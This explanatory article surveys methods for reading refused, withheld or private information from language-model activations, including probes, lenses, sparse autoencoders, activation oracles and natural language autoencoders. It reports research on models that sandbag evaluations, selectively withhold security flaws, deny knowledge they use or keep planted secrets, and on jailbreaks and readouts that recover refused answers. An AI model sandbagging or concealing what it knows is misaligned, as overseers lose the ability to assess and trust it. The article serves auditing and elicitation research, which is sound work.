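# Reading refused, withheld and private information from a language model's activations

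## What is an activation readout, and what can a model withhold?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. An activation readout is any method that decodes information from those numbers without changing the model's computation. Readouts attract interest because a model may refuse a question, fail a test or deny a fact while its activations contain the information. How much someone can recover depends on the readout and on whether the activations contained the information at all.

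### From text to word probabilities

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token in training. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the embedding as the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position. Every layer of the model adds its output to that vector.

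Each layer makes two additions. An attention block gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP) then works on each position separately. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, write the step like this, leaving out some rescaling:

r′ = r + Attention(r), and then r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

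The layer takes in the vector r and outputs r″. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponentiated score by their sum, so the results are positive and sum to one. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

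In the prompt "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" starts as the embedding of a very common word. Attention blocks add information from "capital" and "France", feed-forward blocks add more, and by the last layer the vector gives "Paris" a high score.

The model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per position at each layer, so a 100-token prompt leaves about 13 million values in the residual stream. The last position is a natural place to look because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole input.

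The additive design also helps to explain why readouts work. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a channel through which layers communicate. Information added by one layer persists until another layer deletes it. They saw hints that some components do delete information, so it usually persists but may not. Still, a trace of a name in the prompt can remain many layers after the model first processed it.

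### Who can see activations, and who wants to

A person typing into a chatbot doesn't see the model's activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels: black-box (send inputs, see outputs), grey-box (a limited view of the internals) and white-box (everything, including activations and the ability to train the model further). The paper places some views of activations under grey-box, while many researchers call any method that needs internals white-box. Under either label, a readout requires access to activations, which companies often don't give outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes outside access to model internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion.

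Three parties might use a readout. The first is an evaluator, who wants to know what a model can do or is likely to do, ideally before release. Developers can use readouts this way on their own models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company used one in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The second is someone who wants content that a model refuses to give. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, this person has access to every activation. The third is an eavesdropper, who wants another person's text and needs the activations it produced. In split inference, a customer's machine runs a model's first layers and sends the resulting activations to a provider's machine, which runs the rest, so the provider has what an eavesdropper needs.

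How much a readout must recover to be useful depends on who is using it. An evaluator can act on a strong hint that a capability exists. Someone seeking an answer the model refused to give needs that answer in enough detail to use it. An eavesdropper needs names and figures, not just the topic.

### Five things a model can withhold

Withholding need not involve any intention. The word covers five situations in which information fails to reach the output.

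The plainest kind of withheld information is an answer that a model openly refuses to give, such as a country's average IQ. Shrivastava and Holtzman recovered many such answers with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activation values that researchers fit on labelled examples. The probe predicted what the same model said after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round its refusals, rather than the true values, which the researchers neither had nor endorsed. They call getting an answer through a jailbreak generative access, and getting it through a probe representational access.

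A sandbagged capability gives no such signal, because the output looks like a genuine failure. Sandbagging means performing below one's real capability on an evaluation, by design or by strategy. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts a typical case, in which a model did worse when told that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The underperformance can also be selective. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained a code-scanning model to report the security flaws that a weaker reviewer would catch and withhold the ones that the reviewer would miss. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that careless training could also instil sandbagging by accident, for example when a developer trains away explicit refusals and gets hidden underperformance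 instead.

Some models use a fact but deny knowing it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model that consistently gave advice suited to a female user. When asked about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information about it.

Some training, called unlearning, is meant to erase knowledge, such as facts about a fictitious author or a piece of hazardous biology. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that unlearning often only keeps the knowledge out of the model's output. The argument splits the model into a backbone, which builds the internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can reduce the information visible in the output to almost zero. But the information in the representations has a lower bound that depends only on the backbone,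 so changing the decoder can't reduce that bound. By the same logic, a method that changed the backbone enough could reduce it.

Private text in the prompt differs from the other kinds of withheld information because the model never had to learn it. For example, a user might paste in a medical letter and ask for a summary without names. The model leaves the names out of the summary, but they have still passed through every layer. The private text may also belong to whoever set the model up. Cywiński and colleagues trained another model to obey an encoded instruction in its prompt and never reveal what the instruction said. This case overlaps with the one where a model denies knowing a fact that it is using.

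### Why a readout can come back empty

A readout may find nothing because the model never learned the information. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) call this an empty shelf in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. In their example, if the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club never entered the weights, no method can decode it. Empty shelves are rare for well-documented facts in large models. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. We can infer little from this about material that is scarce in training data, which is the focus of much of the worry about hazardous knowledge.

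Another explanation is that the information is in the weights but the model did not compute it for this input. Weights are fixed after training and hold what the model learned, while activations hold only what it worked out while processing a particular text. Calderon and colleagues found that the same frontier models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when they answered without intermediate reasoning. A model might answer a question about Oasis's first gig but fail when asked about the same fact in reverse. The study looked only at outputs, so it cannot show how far the network got in retrieving the missing facts.

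Refusal can have the same effect. Cywiński and colleagues found that asking their models for the secret directly made white-box methods less effective, because a model can refuse without computing the secret. Inputs that force the model to use the information, such as a request for a hint, work better.

Other work suggests that a model's activations can hold quite a lot of information that its output doesn't show. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model knew the answer to a question by pairing correct answers with plausible wrong ones and counting the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They scored the answers first with the model's own output probabilities and then with a linear classifier that read its activations. Across three open-weight models, the classifier's scores showed more knowledge, with an average relative gap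 of 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

This is strong evidence that outputs understate what a model has stored, but the classifier's task was easier than that of most readouts. It judged candidate answers that the researchers supplied, and recognising "Oasis" is easier than producing it from the question. Calderon and colleagues add that a better prompt may be enough to elicit knowledge that seems reachable only through the model's internals.

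The remaining explanation is that the model computed the information but the reader missed it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to give clues about a secret word without saying it. They then tried to recover the word with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the clearest comparison, an oracle trained on the original model gave the exact word 94% of the time, while oracles trained on a model hiding that same word did so 35% of the time. Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to report it, so the reader was at fault. Readers also make the opposite error. Anthropic warns that its own reader sometimes invents details that were not in the text.

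### Reading against editing, elicitation against detection

Unlike a readout, which leaves the model's answer unchanged, an activation edit alters the activations while the model runs in order to change its answer. The crudest edit adds random noise to the residual stream to try to disrupt whatever keeps the model from revealing a secret. Cywiński and colleagues tried this with little success. More targeted edits have worked better. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, restored the full capability of three sandbagging models by resetting a single direction in the residual stream, at one layer, to its value when the model answers honestly. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a vector computed from English questions brought back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, apparently through a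 shift shared across the model's languages.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Shrivastava and Holtzman therefore also tested whether their probes' values matched the choices the models made when comparing two countries or occupations. An edit that restores correct answers shows that the model can act on the information, although the edit itself may have supplied the answer. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem with prompts in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. If a model translates French only when the prompt includes a French dictionary, the translation is not evidence that the model already knew French.

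Evaluators also need to distinguish elicitation, which brings out what a model knows or can do regardless of what was holding it back, from detection, which determines whether the model was sandbagging. Detection has to clear honest models as well as identify sandbagging ones. Taylor and colleagues elicited full performance from every sandbagging model they tested by training it on one correct demonstration. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score was not enough to show that a model had been sandbagging.

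### Why researchers plant the answer

All of this is hard to study in an ordinary model. A low score is sandbagging only if the model is capable of a higher one, and *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that the evaluator may not know the model's real capability. An empty readout is also ambiguous when nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models they train to show a behaviour, so that they know the right answer when they test a method.

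The standard model organism for hidden capabilities is the password-locked model, which Greenblatt and colleagues introduced. They fine-tune a strong model on a much weaker model's answers to ordinary prompts and a strong model's answers to prompts with a password around them. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter coding model learned to imitate the poor code of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt included the password. In their terms, the locked model possesses the capability, because some reasonable prompt brings it out, but does not exhibit it by default. Taylor and colleagues used the password to check that their sandbagging models had not simply lost the skill, requiring them to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test.

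Tests that use planted secrets can still mislead. Finke and colleagues argue that password-locked models reveal their hidden capabilities too easily, so a method's success on them proves little. They set three conditions for a model organism: it underperforms only where its overseer would fail too, it keeps withholding under pressure, and it demonstrably retains what it withholds. As evidence for the third, they have a judge check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the correct flaw.

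A model's training can also make its secret unrealistically easy to read. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their secret-keeping models on narrow data alone. This skewed the models' activations towards the secret, and white-box methods looked unrealistically good on one of them. The researchers then mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. Taylor and colleagues see the opposite bias in the models they trained for their own study. Models trained directly to underperform do not have to reason about it first, so they may be harder to catch than a model that works out its strategy in writing.

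## How are activations turned into words or answers?

A readout turns the thousands of numbers in an activation into something a person can use, such as a score, a word or a paragraph. The simplest method, the linear probe, returns one number. The most elaborate uses two extra language models and returns several snippets of text. The more expressive methods can reveal information nobody thought to look for, but they can also produce fluent claims that the activation doesn't support.

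### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts the answer to one question, which the researcher chooses in advance. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Researchers fit the weights using activations paired with known answers, such as the post-jailbreak answers that Shrivastava and Holtzman used.

A common way to fit the weights is ridge regression, which has an exact formula:

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

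Here A is a table of activations with one row per example, and y is the list of known answers. With 200 countries and activations of 4,096 numbers, A has 200 rows and 4,096 columns, y has 200 entries, and w has 4,096 weights. Aᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The product Aᵀy multiplies each activation number by the answer and sums over all the examples, so it shows which numbers tend to go with high answers. AᵀA multiplies every pair of activation numbers together and sums in the same way. Multiplying by the inverse (the ⁻¹) corrects for numbers that rise and fall together, so that the probe doesn't count the same evidence twice. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ is a positive number that the researcher picks.

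These weights minimise the sum of the squared errors of the predictions plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger λ pulls the weights towards zero. Suppose each activation is a single number, and two examples have activations of 1 and 2 and answers of 2 and 4. With λ = 0, the weight is (1×2 + 2×4) / (1² + 2²) = 2, which fits both answers perfectly. With λ = 5, the denominator rises from 5 to 10 and the weight falls to 1.

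A worse fit can be worth accepting because 200 examples are too few to determine 4,096 weights. Infinitely many sets of weights could fit the same answers exactly, many of them by relying on coincidences. The penalty guarantees a unique solution, as *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) explains, and the same formula can sort examples into categories if y codes each category with ones and zeros. *Simfluence* (2023) credits the method to a 1970 paper by Hoerl and Kennard. A researcher can also find the weights through many small corrections instead of one calculation. *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2026) shows that this gives the same answer if the corrections are small enough.

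A probe's success is easy to overinterpret. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the model may never use the information a probe finds, which can be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the property instead of the property itself. For example, a probe for a country's wealth might be detecting its continent.

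A very flexible probe can score well by fitting noise. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. The researcher gives the examples random labels, trains the same kind of probe on them, and subtracts that probe's accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scored 90% on the real task and 85% on the random one, the five-point difference would be weak evidence that the activations encode the property.

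A probe can also fail because the information is stored in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Shrivastava and Holtzman think non-linear probes could probably decode much information of the kind they studied. They also note that their results depend on the choice of labels. They used only the model's most likely answer, and a weighted average over several likely answers would probably have changed the results.

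For an evaluator, though, the biggest drawback is needing labels at all, because someone must already suspect what the model is withholding and have examples of it.

### The logit lens and its relatives

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training data. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to a vector from an earlier layer. The resulting token scores, called logits, show which tokens the model would be most likely to output if it stopped at that layer.

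A toy model has a vocabulary of three words and activations of three numbers. It was trained to give clues about the word "gold" without saying it. Each word has its own vector in the unembedding matrix: "gold" is (1,1,0), "clue" is (1,0,1) and "the" is (0,1,1). A word's logit is its vector multiplied by the activation entry by entry, with the products added up. For a middle-layer activation of (2,1,0), the logit of "gold" is 2×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 3. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

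| | gold | clue | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer (2,1,0): logits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle layer: probabilities | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Final layer (1,0,2): logits | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Final layer: probabilities | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The logit lens ranks "gold" first in the middle of the model, but later layers change the vector to (1,0,2) and the model outputs "clue". Someone reading only the output would never see "gold".

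The toy example works because the middle layer uses the same format as the last one. In real models, the formats may differ, and Barez and colleagues consider this mismatch the method's critical limitation. Suppose the middle layer stored the same three numbers in reverse order, as (0,1,2). Later layers could still use them, but the lens would wrongly give "gold" a logit of 1, "clue" 2 and "the" 3.

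A similar method skips the unembedding matrix and finds the tokens whose input embeddings are closest in direction to the activation. Cywiński and colleagues included it because it might return whole words for the concept instead of guesses about the next token. On their model that hid the user's gender, it sometimes returned words for both genders.

The tuned lens tries to fix the mismatch by learning a matrix and an offset for each layer that convert its activations to the last layer's format. Training requires ordinary text but no labels, because the target is the model's own final output. That target can hide withheld information. In the toy example, a perfectly trained tuned lens would turn the middle-layer vector into the prediction "clue", which the model later outputs, and "gold" would disappear from the readout. Barez and colleagues report that tuned lenses skip over intermediate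 steps more than the plain logit lens.

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which asks how an activation influences what comes later. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final-layer vectors, at the current position and every later one, would move if a number in the activation moved slightly. Averaging these tables over many prompts gives one matrix per layer, J. The readout is then

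softmax(W norm(Jh))

where h is the activation, norm is the model's usual final rescaling and W is the unembedding matrix. A token ranks highly if the activation tends to push the model towards saying it, now or later. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readouts were noisy, and later ones collapsed into the model's output.

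All of these lenses return single tokens, but many concepts need more than one. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. A model should work out "black hole" on the way to answering "event horizon", but the J-lens shows only "black", in eighth place, which could equally be the start of "black coffee". Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't help, because "hole black" would have the same average.

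Their own method, Concept Lens, has the model complete promising tokens into phrases, using the original prompt as a guide. It then places each phrase in a fixed, neutral text, derives a vector for the phrase from the activations that follow, and compares this vector with the activation under study. The comparison is needed because a phrase could come from the prompt rather than the activation. On 2,400 test prompts, the right phrase reached the top ten 37% of the time with the J-lens and 55% with a variant called the R-lens, averaged over five models. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, this rose to 80–99%, depending on the model and lens. The method is therefore much better at ranking the right phrase than at generating it, so a phrase's absence from the results is weak evidence that the activation didn't contain the concept.

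### Sparse autoencoders

Ideas like "the user is a woman" or "this is a guessing game" are hard to express as a single vocabulary token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its own units, called features, from a large collection of unlabeled activations. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and the SAE is trained to rebuild each activation by adding up a few features.

The SAE has two parts. An encoder takes in the activation h and outputs z, a list with one strength per feature, nearly all of them zero. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a rebuilt activation, ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises

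‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer versions keep only the strongest features, commonly 32 to 150. The full list of features is much longer. For middle layers, Barez and colleagues give four to eight times the length of the activation as standard, which is roughly 16,000 to 33,000 features for an activation of 4,096 numbers.

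In the toy model, suppose an SAE has learned a feature for metals, (1,1,0), one for guessing games, (1,0,0), and one for jewellery, (0,1,0). The middle-layer activation (2,1,0) is then one part metals plus one part guessing games, but it is also two parts guessing games plus one part jewellery. Both versions use two features and rebuild the activation exactly. The training penalty is lower for the metals version, because its strengths add up to 2 rather than 3, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses the metals and guessing games features. Barez and colleagues recommend treating an SAE's output as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

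The features also come without labels. Researchers or a language model look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what those texts have in common. A label such as "metals" is therefore an interpretation and can be wrong even when the decomposition is good.

A reader also has to decide which active features deserve attention, since some respond to almost any text. Cywiński and colleagues ranked them with a score adapted from document search:

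score = mean activation × log(1/frequency)

The mean is the feature's average strength over the chosen tokens of the prompt. The frequency is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature is active. A feature with a mean of 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores 5 × log 2, or about 3.5, while one with a mean of 3 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 3 × log 10,000, or about 27.6. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses a later variant that first subtracts the feature's usual activation, so a feature must be stronger than normal to score well. The study also generated its feature descriptions from text with the sensitive topics filtered out, because the descriptions could otherwise have leaked the facts the auditor was looking for.

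*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) used models trained to hint at a secret word. In most cases, a single feature clearly matched the word. For "dance", several features matched and none stood out.

SAEs can also miss a concept that is clearly present. One cause is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" has taken its place. In a badly tuned SAE, between 10% and 50% of the features may hardly ever activate. Training the same SAE again from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features, although the common and clear ones tend to reappear. According to the survey, a probe is more reliable when the target is already known.

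The format of the readout also matters. Cywiński and colleagues gave their readouts to a second language model, the auditor, which had to guess the secret. Lists of tokens helped the auditor more than written descriptions of SAE features, which were often too broad to identify a specific secret.

### Letting a language model do the reading

Probes and SAEs produce numbers that a person has to interpret. For this step, an activation verbalizer uses a language model, which takes activations as input and responds in words.

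The earliest versions needed no training. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) runs the model on a second prompt and overwrites one of its vectors with the activation under study. For example, the researcher can use the prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and put the activation at the question mark. The model tends to continue the pattern, so it repeats whatever word the activation seems to stand for. SelfIE, from the same year, works similarly. Researchers can also use other prompts to get more than a name. If they patch in the vector for "United Kingdom" and ask for the largest city, the model may answer "London". That answer could have been in the activation, or the model could have added it while answering.

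Patching gives a model a kind of input it has never processed before, because ordinary text doesn't put a vector from one place in the middle of another. The result can distort or lose part of what the activation contained. Gong and colleagues also cite evidence that familiar word associations can override the patched information, leading the model to produce a plausible description of the wrong thing.

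Activations are an unfamiliar input for a language model, so *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a model to read them. The training needs activations paired with questions and correct answers, but it is hard to know what an activation contains. The researchers therefore put the information there themselves. In one example, an instruction asks for a reply with a brief sense of "triumphant hubris". The researchers save the target model's activations as it processes the instruction, then train a second model, the decoder, to take in those activations and answer a question about how the assistant will respond. The correct answer mentions self-assured victory. A commercial language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers, so the dataset was cheap to extend.

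The decoder can now answer open questions, but its training examples limit how well it does so. If it is trained on a small or uniform dataset, it may memorise which activations go with which phrases. It may also reconstruct the original text from the activation and answer from that text, as any chatbot could, which is harder to detect. Its answers would then reveal little about how the target model was processing the text.

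Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept the question-and-answer format and broadened the training. Their aim was a reader that could answer any question about an activation, including questions unlike those in its training data. They used about one million examples of three kinds:

| Training task | Examples | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the text just before or after the activations | 600,000 | The text itself, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations |
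| Answer a yes/no question, such as whether a statement is true | 336,000 | Seven labelled datasets with 48,000 examples each |
| Answer a question about the assistant's hidden instructions | 64,000 | The LatentQA dataset |

The largest part of the training data, text prediction, needs no labelling, so researchers could extend it almost without limit. It also seems to help with more than predicting text. Of two oracles trained on 400,000 examples each, the one whose examples were 60% text prediction did better on most tests than the one trained only on the other two tasks. Training on the full million examples improved results further.

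To use an oracle, a researcher writes a prompt with the layer number, one placeholder for each activation and a question, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. The researcher then adds the activations at the placeholders, early in the oracle's own computation:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the vector already at the placeholder, v is the activation under study, and the bars denote length. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. If h is (3,4), with length 5, and v is (0,10), the result is (3,4) + 5×(0,1) = (3,9). This lets the oracle take vectors of very different sizes, including the difference between two models' activations. Earlier work replaced h instead of adding to it, but when the researchers tried this at their chosen layer, activation lengths grew about 100,000-fold during training.

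The training examples used activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model's layers. Many used only one activation. The researchers favoured such inputs for the yes/no questions because the oracle could have reconstructed the text from a full sequence and classified that instead. Training took only about 10 hours on a single H100 processor for a model with 8 billion parameters. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original model, but the researchers then used them on altered copies, including some that hid secrets.

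An oracle was not trained to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little information, and its answers don't show when to distrust them. Karvonen and colleagues list frequent wrong guesses among its main limitations.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) later compared trained and untrained readers on the same test. Each reader was given the activation at the last token of a text of at most 64 tokens, then asked one question about the gist and one about a detail. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the untrained readers averaged 0.03 (Patchscopes) and 0.12 (SelfIE), while the trained readers averaged 0.42 (activation oracles) and 0.48 (LatentQA). Results for a larger Mistral model followed the same order. Training made a large difference, but even the trained readers lost about half the marks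 on these short texts.

The errors included both missing and false details. Given a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, with a date and the host's name, a verbalizer might output only that an award ceremony took place, or it might confidently name the wrong host. When a reader answers a question directly, nobody can tell whether it failed to extract the information or lost it while answering.

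Zhao and colleagues therefore split the job between two models. The first writes out the text it recovers from the activation, without seeing any question, and the second answers from that text alone. They rewarded the first model during training for preserving the gist, details, names and numbers. On the same test with Llama activations, this raised the score to 0.61, although 28% of the recovered texts had become highly repetitive. A person can inspect the recovered text before relying on an answer. But the method is designed to recover the input, so it suits private text in a prompt better than a fact that is stored in the model being read but absent from the prompt.

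### Natural language autoencoders

A question can also steer an oracle towards an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a model's response to a query on electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names. These oracles had a narrower training set than those of Karvonen and colleagues, which probably made the problem worse. Still, an oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can produce a plausible yes without using the activations.

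The natural language autoencoder (NLA), the paper's main subject, does not take a question as input. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of it in under 500 tokens. The reconstructor then predicts the activation from the description alone. This is the same idea as an SAE, but with text in place of the list of feature strengths. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have contained the information needed to produce it.

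Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt version:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is the verbalizer's description and R(z) is what the reconstructor makes of it. The two models learn in different ways. The reconstructor can compare its output with the original activation and correct itself directly. The verbalizer's output is text, which offers no such direct route, so it learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

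The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained. They divide L by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. A score of 0 means the method does no better than that guess, and 1 is perfect.

An NLA can be trained on unlabelled text because the verbalizer doesn't need to be given the meaning of each activation. But at first the verbalizer cannot interpret activations and writes nonsense, so the researchers gave both models a warm start. They cut off pieces of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be thinking about at each cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the descriptions. After the warm start, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the main training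 raised this to 60–80%.

The researchers acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases. The first descriptions are one model's guesses about what another model might be thinking, and their style of short paragraphs with topic headings persists to the end of training. To limit the biases, the researchers used mainly ordinary text rather than conversations, where Claude would have been more likely to second-guess an assistant.

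A description can be false even when the reconstruction is good, because the training objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code, and in early runs without a warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising. The finished NLAs showed little sign of this. Paraphrasing their descriptions, shuffling the points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

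But a description can be false in its ordinary meaning and still help the reconstructor. Suppose the toy activation (2,1,0) comes from a model that is hiding the word "gold", and the verbalizer writes "silver". Texts about silver and gold probably produce similar activations, so the reconstructor might return (1.9, 1, 0.1). The squared error is 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the average activation is (1,1,1), guessing the average would give a squared error of 2. The description would then score 1 − 0.02/2 = 0.99 on this example, even though it names the wrong secret word.

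Something like this happens in real NLAs. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA got the theme right but invented a detail, naming a chronicle, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage on average, but deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones, so training can reward a false claim that is related to the text. This may help explain why the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued and reconstruction improved. The measurements were too noisy to separate true claims from false ones in any single description.

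The score is also an average over all the numbers in an activation. A score of 60–80% leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained, and a name or a date might account for very little of the total. An NLA could therefore leave out the one fact an auditor wants and still score almost as well.

The descriptions can still be useful despite these weaknesses. Their claims about themes are more often true than their claims about details, and a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens is more often true than one that appears once. The researchers found both patterns in claims about the input text, which they could check. It is harder to establish whether the patterns also hold for claims about what a model believes or intends, because there is nothing comparable to check those against.

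Linear probes and SAEs are less able than an NLA to add information that isn't in the activation, because they only apply simple operations to it. An NLA may pick up information stored in a form that those operations miss, but it needs far more compute. Training one for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and each activation then needs about 500 tokens of output. This makes it impractical to read every position in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens, so the auditor has to choose which positions to read.

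## Do refusal training and unlearning remove knowledge from the activations?

Refusal training changes a model's outputs far more than its stored knowledge, and probes can still read some of the refused information. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge, but in tests from 2025 and 2026 the knowledge often remained in the activations or returned after a little retraining. Leaving the material out of the training data works better, although the model can still use the information if someone puts it in the prompt.

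### Predicting refused answers

Shrivastava and Holtzman tested whether probes could predict what three open-weight chat models would say if they didn't refuse. The models were Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 2B, and Yi-6B-Chat. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 fictional people. All the answers were numbers, such as a country's homicide rate, the share of people in an occupation who have a criminal record, or a leader's IQ.

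To get answers for training probes, the researchers bypassed the refusals and recorded the number each model gave. Then, in a new context, they gave each model the neutral sentence "This document describes [entity]" and saved the activations at its last token. The sentence doesn't mention IQ or crime, so the activations contain only what the model computes by default about an entity such as Portugal. For each layer, they trained a ridge probe to predict the recorded number from these activations and tested it on held-out examples.

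The researchers scored the probes by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predictions rise in a straight line with the answers and 0 when the two have no linear relationship. For the larger Gemma model, correlations were around 0.7 for most attributes of occupations, and some exceeded 0.9. The correlation for a country's average IQ exceeded 0.8 across the models. The two smaller models generally did worse, though many of their correlations were around 0.6. Countries gave the best results on average, while probes for political leaders and fictional people were much weaker. Each score comes from the best-performing layer, so the results look slightly better than if the researchers had chosen the layer in advance.

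A high correlation still leaves a lot of error in individual predictions. If a well-calibrated probe's predictions have correlation r with the model's answers, its typical error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of those answers. Suppose a model's answers about national IQ have a standard deviation of 10 points. Always guessing the average gives a typical error of 10 points. A probe with a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 6, and one with a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to about 4.4. Such a probe can rank countries quite well but often misses the exact number the model would give.

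The researchers also tested whether the information was there before refusal training. Every chat model starts as a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to refuse. The researchers asked the three base models the same questions directly, trained probes on their activations and answers, and applied those probes unchanged to the chat models. For many attributes, these probes predicted the chat models' answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models. They often failed on political leaders and fictional people, where the chat-model probes had also tended to do badly. If refusal training had erased or moved the information, the base-model probes should have failed everywhere.

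*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found similar stability in larger models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to tell harmful requests from safe ones, then applied each probe to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's writing. The direction separating harmful from safe requests had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked almost as well as before, and sometimes better. On the main test set, their AUC (the probability that a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random safe one) changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

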